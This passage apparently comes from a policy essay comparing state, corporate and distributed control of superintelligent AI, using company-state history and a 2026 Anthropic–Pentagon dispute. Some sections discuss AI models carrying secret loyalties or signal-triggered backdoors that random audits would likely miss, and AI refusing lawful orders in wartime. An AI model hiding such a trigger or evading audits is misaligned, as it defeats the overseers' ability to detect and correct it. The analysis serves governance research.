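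Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remained. He admits these are guesses, and the exact figures deserve little weight. It is plausible that having fewer countries would raise the risk, but comparison with freer neighbors may restrain governments less than he thinks. North Korea has existed beside a much richer and freer South Korea for decades without becoming less repressive, because it controls what its people see and where they can go.

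A world government could have elections, independent courts and strong regional governments, and these might protect people better than foreign rivals ever have. But if these safeguards failed, there would be no foreign army to intervene, as Vietnam's did in Cambodia.

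## Would companies or wide distribution be safer?

According to Reply 6, superintelligent AI may be more dangerous in the hands of companies, or spread widely, than in the hands of a government, even if nobody could rescue people from that government. The death tolls of governments cannot settle this, because most companies have never had an army and would kill fewer people for that reason alone. A fair comparison needs private rulers who had their own soldiers and territory. There have been several, and some of them behaved terribly.

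### The Dutch on the Banda Islands

The Dutch East India Company was a company-state, a chartered company that governed territory and kept its own armed forces. The Dutch Republic gave it the right to make treaties, wage war and build forts in Asia. In the early seventeenth century, the Banda Islands, now part of Indonesia, were the world's only source of nutmeg. The company forced the islanders to sign contracts to sell only to the Dutch, but the islanders broke these contracts, partly because English merchants paid better.

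By 1614 the company's directors had decided to conquer the islands even if it meant destroying the population. In 1621 the governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, arrived with nearly 2,000 soldiers and took the main island, Lontor, in two days. Its leaders accepted his terms, but most islanders fled to the hills and kept fighting. Coen's men tortured the leaders until they confessed to a conspiracy, beheaded some of them, and destroyed villages to force everyone else to surrender.

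Coen reported that about 2,500 people had died on Lontor from hunger, misery or fighting. The historian Hans Straver gives a similar figure, out of a population of 4,500 to 5,000, and thinks the Dutch enslaved another 1,700. Other historians estimate that the population of all the islands fell from about 15,000 to 1,000, but that loss includes people who fled or were enslaved. Even 2,500 deaths would mean that about half the people of Lontor died within a year, a larger share than the Khmer Rouge killed in Cambodia by Rummel's middle estimate.

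Competition had given the islanders some protection, since they could sell to the English, but the company removed that competition by force. The Dutch and English governments intervened in 1619, but only to make their two companies share the spice trade, and nobody stopped the conquest. The company brought in slaves to grow the nutmeg, and slavery in the Dutch East Indies lasted until 1860, decades after the Dutch state had taken over the bankrupt company's possessions.

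### Bengal under the East India Company

The English East India Company became the dominant power in Bengal after defeating the nawab, Bengal's governor, in 1757. From 1765 it had the right to collect the province's taxes, while the nawab remained responsible for civil administration. The company therefore had the money and the army without most of the duties of a government. Within a few years it had raised land revenue by about 30 percent.

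Crops failed in 1768 and 1769. In January 1770 a senior company official, John Cartier, proposed cutting land taxes by about 7 percent in the worst-hit areas, but he changed his mind ten days later because people were still paying them. The company's council then raised taxes by 10 percent. The company bought rice for its troops, and some of its employees cornered local grain markets. It also helped pay for free rice in Calcutta and Burdwan, but this fed only about 3,000 people a day in a famine that affected some 30 million.

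Company officials thought at the time that about 10 million people had died. The historian Rajat Datta puts the toll at 1.2 million. The demographer Tim Dyson considers 10 million barely credible, because nobody had reliable population figures and many of the missing had moved away.

Drought started the famine, and the company did not want its taxpayers to die. Anyone who excludes Mao's famine from the count of deliberate killing has to exclude this one too. But the company was plainly not benevolent, since it kept collecting taxes after its own officials reported mass death.

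The East India Company's victories had removed the only local army that could resist it, and its directors in London were months away by sea. Parliament gained some control only when the company ran short of money and asked for a loan in 1772. The Regulating Act followed in 1773, a government board began supervising the company's Indian policy in 1784, and the Crown took over in 1858 after a huge rebellion. Famines continued under the Crown, and between 5.6 and 9.6 million people died in the famine of 1876 to 1878.

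### One king in two countries

Leopold II ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time under very different limits. In Belgium he needed the cooperation of ministers and a parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave many more men the vote. In the Congo Free State he ruled by decree. Bueno de Mesquita, who helped develop selectorate theory, has treated this as a natural experiment in which the ruler was the same and only the limits on him differed.

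Apart from the difference in limits, Leopold, like many Europeans of his time, may have cared less about Africans than about Belgians. The French government answered to voters at home, yet it copied his system of handing land to private companies in its own neighboring colony. Racism and weak checks probably both mattered, and the Congolese had no vote to protect themselves against either.

The companies that leased land from Leopold committed some of the worst abuses themselves. The Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company had its own armed guards and normally demanded three to four kilos of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. It imprisoned the chiefs of villages that fell behind, and one of its posts held 44 chiefs in July 1902.

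Estimates of the fall in the Congo's population range from 1.2 million to 10 million. Adam Hochschild's popular history uses the highest figure. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson concluded in 2020 that a fall of 1 to 5 million was possible, with the low end most plausible. There was no census until 1924. Disease killed more people than violence, though forced labor made the disease worse by leaving people hungry. Rummel's figure of 10 million murders is therefore probably much too high.

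Missionaries and campaigners publicized the abuses, and a British consul, Roger Casement, confirmed many of them in an official report. Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908, eighteen years after the first international protest. Conditions improved greatly, but the new administration kept many of Leopold's officials and used taxes to push people into working for Europeans.

### Were they governments?

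Someone who distrusts governments could reply that these rulers were governments in all but name. They taxed people, punished them and kept armies, and Rummel would count their killings as democide. A defender of free markets could add that the two East India companies got their monopolies from states, so they are poor evidence about ordinary businesses.

Both replies are reasonable, but neither makes a company with superintelligent AI look safe. If a company becomes a government once it has soldiers and subjects, a company whose AI could do the work of soldiers and police might become one too, and the argument against state control would then apply to it. If the East India companies were still companies, private owners have a bad record of their own.

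These cases are not a random sample. The Hudson's Bay Company claimed authority over a vast part of Canada for two centuries and committed no massacre like the one on Banda. It had few soldiers and depended on Indigenous trappers for its furs. That contrast supports Premise 2, that the danger comes from great power under weak checks, better than it supports the idea that governments are uniquely dangerous.

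### Killing without a government

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government live in constant fear of one another, so almost any ruler is better than none. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker gave modern evidence for a similar view. Skeletons from 21 prehistoric sites suggested that violence had caused about 15 percent of deaths on average. In studies of more recent stateless societies, war caused about 14 percent of deaths among hunter-gatherers and 25 percent among people who also farmed. Pinker estimated the worldwide share in the twentieth century at about 3 percent, even counting genocides and man-made famines.

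Several anthropologists dispute these figures. Brian Ferguson argued in 2013 that the prehistoric sites Pinker used were unusually violent, and that many other excavations show little sign of war. The more recent studies also include killings by outsiders. Among the Aché of Paraguay, for example, settlers did much of the killing that Pinker counts as tribal warfare.

Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal incidents in 21 societies of nomadic foragers and found that most arose from personal or family disputes rather than war. Their finding is a good objection to the idea that nomadic foragers were always at war, but a weaker one to Hobbes, who thought people needed a government to prevent murder as well.

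Population size also complicates the comparison. A raid that kills five people in a village of 100 kills 5 percent of the population, while a country of 10 million would have to lose 500,000 people to reach the same share. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found in 2017 that the share of people killed in war tends to fall as populations grow, with or without a state. Governments may therefore deserve less credit for the lower share than Pinker gives them.

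Murder is still a serious problem where governments are weak. The United Nations estimates that homicide killed about 440,000 people a year from 2019 to 2021, more than armed conflict and terrorism combined. At that rate, homicide would kill 44 million people in a century, roughly half of the 84 million deaths that Butcher and colleagues' source attributes to genocide and mass killing since 1900. Premise 1 still holds, but murder is much closer to government killing in scale than terrorism is.

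A bad enough government can be worse than none. In the late 1980s Somalia's dictator, Siad Barre, bombed one of his own cities and killed tens of thousands of people from the Isaaq clan. The economist Peter Leeson found that most measures of welfare in Somalia were better in the early 2000s, when it had no working central government, than in Barre's last years. But his comparison leaves out the early 1990s, when civil war and famine killed a great many people.

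The Hobbesian reply is a strong argument for having a government, but it does little to support giving that government superintelligent AI, because police can arrest murderers without it. Police might need it if murderers had it too, however, and this is a serious problem for proposals to distribute the technology widely.

### Public ownership and its critics

Writers who favored public ownership in 2026 wanted different things. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes nationalizing the two companies only if they fail financially. Their research would then move to national laboratories supervised by Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the data centers. Public labs could train on properly licensed data, publish their models and ignore advertisers. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI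 labs.

This proposal is much safer than state control of superintelligence, because Schneier and Sanders don't want the labs to build superintelligence. They call it fanciful and antisocial to aim to replace people with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as human experts. But a later president or Congress could change a public lab's goals and use its staff and computers to pursue the new ones.

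Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the companies now and pay their owners nothing. He points to an Anthropic researcher who thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kills everyone within a decade, yet still works there. Ackerman thinks people who take such risks with everyone else's lives have no claim to compensation. This is a powerful argument for taking the technology away from the companies but a weaker one for giving it to the American government, since Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". Nationalization could complete that process unless Congress kept the army and intelligence agencies out.

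Adam Thierer, writing for R Street, opposes both full public ownership and smaller government stakes. He expects either to replace competition with political favoritism, and has some recent evidence. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant. The head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licenses because he disliked their coverage. Thierer fears that officials with similar power over AI companies would use it to control the models' answers.

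His examples show that governments can abuse even limited control, though propping up a steel plant is very different from mass killing. His alternative also depends on competition lasting. If one company's AI improved so quickly that no rival could catch up, leaving that company alone would produce the concentrated power he wants to avoid.

Thierer's best point for this argument comes from Alfred Kahn, an economist who studied regulated industries and later ran the US airline regulator. Kahn observed that officials responsible for an industry's performance come under pressure to protect its companies. A government that owned an AI lab would have an even stronger reason to overlook the lab's failures.

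### Spreading it widely

Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries that a few private companies will decide who can do advanced research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers for people who seemed to be using the model to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He thinks many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but he doesn't consider good intentions a system of governance.

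His remedy is a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share computing power and access to advanced models. He expects more independent researchers to find more mistakes, as they have in medicine and aviation. He rejects "openness at all costs" and is not proposing to give everyone a superintelligent AI. He also admits that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It might therefore improve scrutiny of the most powerful systems without controlling any of them.

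Bengio argues that complete openness could be dangerous. Some people argue that if everyone had an AGI, the good AGIs would defeat the bad ones because most people are good. He replies that this depends on whether attack is easier than defense. For example, someone could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it before anyone had a cure. Developers also cannot fix a model once other people have copies of it.

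If 1,000 people each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of using their AI to cause a catastrophe, and acted independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000). A single government with a 10 percent chance per year would be much safer on this measure, even though it would be a hundred times as likely to cause a catastrophe as any one of those people. The result would be different if good defenses kept each attack small, as they do for most ordinary crime.

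One organization could run AGI and still meet Bengio's condition that nobody should be able to turn it against the common good, provided others could stop the organization from misusing it. He would require organizations that build AGI to include a range of outside interests in their governance, and to let trusted researchers inspect the code without taking copies. This would allow more people to supervise the system without distributing it more widely. It would work only if the outsiders could delay or block decisions, because a powerful organization could otherwise ignore them.

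*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (Herd, 2025) makes the best case that state control could limit the spread of dangerous systems. Fewer projects would mean fewer chances for someone to lose control of an AGI or use it to attack. The United States and China might cooperate to keep AGI from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, while promising to share its economic benefits. But Herd also warns that government control could put enormous power in dangerous hands and make a race between countries more hostile. He does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

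His argument is easier to accept if governments control who may build AGI than if they command it themselves. Chip limits and data center inspections could reduce the number of projects without giving the inspectors an army of machines. Herd's informal version, in which officials quietly follow the companies' progress and take over when AGI seems close, would be much harder for voters or courts to check.

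### Comparing the holders

The table compares the three kinds of holder as they are today, before any of them has superintelligent AI.

| Test | State | Company | Wide distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for mass harm | Already has soldiers, police and prisons | Usually has none of these, though AI might replace them | Small for most people, but one successful attacker might be enough |
| Existing checks | Courts, elections and a free press in democracies, far fewer in dictatorships | Governments, courts, competitors, investors and staff | Police and other people's defenses |
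| Ease of removal | Elections in democracies, usually a coup, revolt or war elsewhere | A board can dismiss its chief executive, and a government can take over the company | No single holder to remove, and no way to recall every copy |

States look worst on the first test. A president who wanted to misuse superintelligent AI would already command an army, while a chief executive would first have to build, buy or take over one, which would give other people time to notice. This advantage could shrink quickly if the company also supplied the army's AI, because software secretly loyal to the company might give it control of the army.

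The second test gives companies a modest advantage over states, because a company in a working democracy has a government above it, while the government has no comparable authority above it. But this advantage depends on the government being able to understand and overrule the company. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in 2025, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The leading companies also understand their systems better than regulators do. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk while still using its AI in operations in Iran. Segal thinks the United States has no settled balance of power between companies and the state. He has little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge in China, so private ownership adds much less protection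 there.

Removal is harder in practice than the table suggests. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Voters can at least remove a president on a fixed date, provided the president allows a fair election. Wide distribution does worst on this test, which is a serious problem if the technology could help someone make a plague.

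A company under a strong democratic government therefore looks somewhat safer than a government that runs the AI itself, and both look safer than giving everyone a dangerous system. Private ownership adds no such safety in a dictatorship that already controls its companies. The ranking could change once a company had superintelligent AI. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company had roughly 200,000 soldiers, yet Parliament could still control it because the company needed a British charter and sometimes British money, and its directors lived in London. AI companies likewise need chips, electricity, staff and the protection of the law. A company whose AI could provide or defend all of these would be much harder for a government to control.

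## Forms of state control and the checks each would leave

If premise 2 is right and the danger comes from great power under weak checks, the form of state control may matter more than whether the state is involved. To compare the forms, we need to know who can give the AI orders, who can see those orders, who can refuse them, and who can remove the person in charge.

### Four arrangements

In a single national project, the government merges the leading AI developers into one organization under the president. He can give it any order through officials he appoints and replace staff who refuse. The Manhattan Project shows how little outsiders might see. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Congress funded it largely without knowing its purpose, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

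Under soft nationalization, private owners keep their companies, but the government gains control through contracts, rules, equity stakes and emergency powers. The Cairo Review expects this to happen in stages. Officials first demand to know what companies are building, then require permission for some training and releases, and later build the models into military and intelligence work. Outright ownership becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. A dangerous new capability could speed up the process, as could a Chinese breakthrough, military dependence on AI, or a major training run that regulators learned about too late.

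The United States has already begun to move toward state control of AI. In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary 30-day process for officials to examine advanced models before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, over a reported way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had apparently alerted officials, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. According to the Cairo Review, China has less reason to seize its AI companies, because it can already steer them through the Party, data rules and the allocation of computing power, and because a takeover might drive away their best researchers.

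A government that only regulates several private developers can fine them or block a release, but cannot tell their models what to do. It can still buy AI as a customer. This differs most clearly from soft nationalization when a company refuses to sell. If the government is an ordinary customer, the company loses only that contract. Officials who can force a sale, or punish the company by driving away its other customers, have some of the power of an owner.

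In a multinational project, several governments develop AI together and a council of members directs the work. The satellite organization Intelsat is a useful precedent because the United States began with most of the technology and shares. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on Intelsat's board. If an AI project had the same cap and required a two-thirds majority for important orders, the leading country would need partners with at least another 27 percent of the votes. But a host government could seize a data center by sending in soldiers, which makes an AI project harder to protect than a satellite in orbit.

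| Form | Who gives the AI orders | Who can see them | Who can refuse | Who can remove the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The president and his appointees | Cleared staff, perhaps a few legislators | Staff, until he replaces them | Voters, or Congress by impeachment |
| Soft nationalization | Companies and government agencies | Agencies, and companies if their contracts allow it | Companies, at the risk of punishment | Boards for executives, voters or Congress for the president |
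| Regulation | Companies and their customers | Companies, and regulators who demand records | Any company, at the cost of lost business | Boards, or regulators with the power to disqualify executives |
| Multinational project | A council of governments | Member governments and their inspectors | A large enough minority of members | The council, which voters influence only indirectly |

The table lists formal powers, which people may be unable or unwilling to use. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War was a test of what happens when a company tries to refuse.

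### Anthropic's refusal

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the Defense Department use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not see what the Department asked Claude and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

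In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide how Claude could be used.

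On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

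Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the decision, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

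Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation on March 26, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief in the other case. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges did not want to manage how the Department obtained vital AI during a war.

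On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law before her, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. But she accepted that the Department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read this second law as covering anyone who might, even with good intentions, manipulate a product so that it stopped working as the government needed. Anthropic could not alter a model after delivering it, but it trained each new version, and the military could not use old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented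 because she thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a company that openly enforced its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20. In the meantime, the Department can keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the broader ban.

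The Department began moving its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the move was nearly finished. Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that the company has made its cybersecurity model, Mythos 5.2, available to vetted public-sector teams on Amazon's US government cloud.

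### Was a company setting military policy?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael told CNBC in November that the company's terms prevented weapons developers from using Claude for their work (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

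This is a serious objection. Voters elect the president but not Anthropic's executives, and the history of company-states is a good reason not to let a company approve military operations one at a time. Michael also had specific grounds for concern. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, though Amodei later told the Department he had no objection to it. Michael also said Anthropic had suggested the Department could call for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two bans.

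However, a ban written into a contract in advance gives a company much less power than a right to approve each operation, because the military can read the terms and buy from someone else. The suggested phone call was closer to what the Pentagon feared, but Anthropic offered it as a way to relax its limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Department also worried that Claude might refuse to cooperate during fighting and that people could die as a result, and that the appeals court found this worry reasonable. The worry is a good reason to keep Claude out of weapons, but it hardly supports Hegseth's original order, which would have stopped a company that supplies the army with boots from using Claude to write its advertisements.

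Anthropic kept its two limits and won one of its cases, but the military still got AI from other companies. Companies may now also face harsher consequences for refusing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the ruling could also apply to a logistics contractor that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. If companies expect such treatment, many will agree to the government's terms without being threatened.

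### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed an order the same day telling officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's name does not mean that the companies had built superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorized access to computer systems, set up internal teams to check these controls, hire outside auditors, and accept oversight by their boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

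By early December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance. A new government task force should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

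These commitments could make accidents and misuse by companies less likely, but none of them limits what a president may tell an AI to do. An auditor could correctly report that a model was secure, reliable and fully under control while the government was using it to persecute people.

### Several suppliers and no single commander

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. This makes it harder for one company to take over the armed forces with software secretly loyal to it, and it fits the evidence that states with several independent security forces have had a lower risk of genocide. How well it works against a president depends on how the government divides the work among the suppliers.

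Suppose four suppliers' systems would each refuse an unlawful order 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the president needs only one of them to obey, at least one will do so about 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7^4). If each system does an essential job that the others cannot take over, he needs all four, and they will all obey less than 1 percent of the time (0.3^4). Military buyers usually want interchangeable suppliers, because they can replace one that fails. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised its concerns.

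At least one of those vendors now advertises similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's defense contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It is unclear how much these terms differ in practice from those the Pentagon rejected. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal "safety theater", but he was criticizing a competitor.

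Forethought also proposes that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. That amount might be small. If 3 percent of a country's military machines could seize the capital, the government would need at least 34 commanders, each controlling less than 3 percent. The commanders would have to work together in a war, and whoever coordinated them might also be able to use them in a coup.

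The rule that two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Their job is to confirm that the order is genuine, and the president needs nobody's consent to give it. A better rule for military AI might allow unified command abroad but require several officials to approve any use against people at home. This would work only if the president could not dismiss those officials, because otherwise he could keep appointing new ones until enough of them agreed.

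### Courts, legislatures and auditors

Courts and legislatures cannot check a president's use of AI if they do not know about it or cannot understand it. Forethought therefore recommends that legislatures develop their own technical expertise and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems. Congress and the courts would need AI that the president could not take away. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA) to supply Claude to all three branches of the US government, but the GSA is part of the executive branch, and on the day of Trump's order it announced that it would suspend Anthropic's models on its own AI platform.

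Notifying legislators may not achieve much either. Hegseth notified congressional committees that he had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but Lin found that the letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered.

Courts can act quickly, as Lin did when she blocked part of the government's action 27 days after Trump announced it. But the other designation stayed in force for almost seven months before the appeals court ruled, and the court upheld it. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judges often defer to the government on national security, and national security is the reason a president would be most likely to give for using AI against his opponents.

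Independent auditors might find a secret loyalty before a model is deployed, but this would be difficult if the model misbehaved only when it received a particular signal. If one in a million possible test questions contained the signal and an auditor asked 10,000 at random, the chance of finding the problem would be about 1 percent. Examining the model's training data and internal workings could improve the odds, but the company would have to grant access and not change the model afterwards. Auditors whom the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to insist on these conditions.

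Even a perfect audit for secret loyalties would not detect a model that openly obeys the president. Auditors would have to test whether the model refuses unlawful orders from its legitimate owner, and someone would have to decide in advance that it should.

### AI that puts the law first

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their users only within the law. Such agents would refuse to violate important parts of constitutional and criminal law, no matter who gave the order. AI models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so programmers would not have to translate every statute into code.

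A law-following AI should in principle satisfy the Pentagon, which asked only for lawful uses, but it will make mistakes about which orders are legal. Suppose the government gives its AI a million orders, of which 100 are unlawful, and the AI wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 lawful orders. It will refuse about 1,000 lawful orders, ten times the number of unlawful ones. Commanders would want a way to override it, and a president could use the same override for a crime. The appeals court's ruling might also let the Department exclude a law-following AI as a supply chain risk if officials feared it would refuse at the wrong moment.

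An AI that follows the law may follow a terrible law. In 1942 President Roosevelt authorized the army to remove people from the West Coast, and the government detained about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens. Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal. An AI that followed the law as Congress and the courts then understood it would probably have helped remove them.

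Officials could also lie to the AI about the facts, or retrain it to accept the president's lawyers as the final authority on the law. Law-following AI would therefore be safest if it had to get a court's approval before taking part in actions such as mass arrests, and if people outside the executive controlled its training.

### Republican limits

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and his co-author Singh propose applying to AI the constitutional limits of the old republican tradition, which divides power so that nobody can dominate everyone else. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney argues that people need protection both from anarchy and from a ruler strong enough to end it. On this view, fear of a foreign rival's AI does not justify giving one's own president unlimited control of a similar system.

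The US Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, so that no president can keep an army indefinitely without the legislature's consent. Congress could apply the same rule to the government's AI by making the chips stop working for the executive unless both houses renewed its authority to use them. The president would then need a majority in each house to keep using the AI, instead of opponents having to assemble one to stop the president, as is usual.

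An expiry date becomes a weaker check as people come to depend on the AI that would shut down. If the same AI ran hospitals, air defenses and pension payments, Congress would hardly dare to let it shut down and would probably renew the president's authority every time. The rule would work better if the AI that Congress might switch off were separate from the systems people needed to survive.

### One unlawful order

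Suppose a president orders the government to detain, without charge, 200,000 citizens who belong to a protest movement. Since 1971, American law has prohibited the government from detaining citizens without authority from Congress, and Congress has not authorized these detentions. The president wants AI to identify the members, find them and direct the police or machines that will arrest them.

In a national project, the president could classify the order and give it to officials he trusted. If the AI refused, he could tell a few engineers to use a version not trained to refuse. Other staff might leak the plan, but the arrests could be over within days. The detainees could then ask federal courts to free them. The country has fewer than 700 federal trial judgeships, so if each prisoner needed a separate hearing, each judge would have nearly 300 cases. A judge could rule on many cases together,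 but someone would still have to release the prisoners, and the president might command the machines guarding them.

Under soft nationalization, the company's contract might forbid this kind of surveillance. But if the contract worked as Anthropic's did, the company could not see the order and might learn about it from the news. If it found out, it could refuse to supply new models and go to court. The president could keep using the models he already had while he looked for another supplier, as the military kept using Claude after the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

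If the government only regulated private developers, the president would have to buy the AI he needed. A company could refuse without risking its other business, and could insist on monitoring how he used its models, but he might still find a company that was willing. He would also still have the police, the army and existing government databases, so regulation would not prevent a mass detention like the one in 1942. It would mainly deny him an AI workforce that made the cooperation of police officers and soldiers unnecessary.

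In a multinational project, he would have to ask the council for permission to use its AI, so foreign governments would learn of the plan before the arrests began. A third of the votes might be enough to block the request. But some members might vote for it because they could want the same favor later, and the host government could seize the data center if the council refused. The project would protect the 200,000 best if its computers were spread across several countries and no country could run the most capable AI alone.
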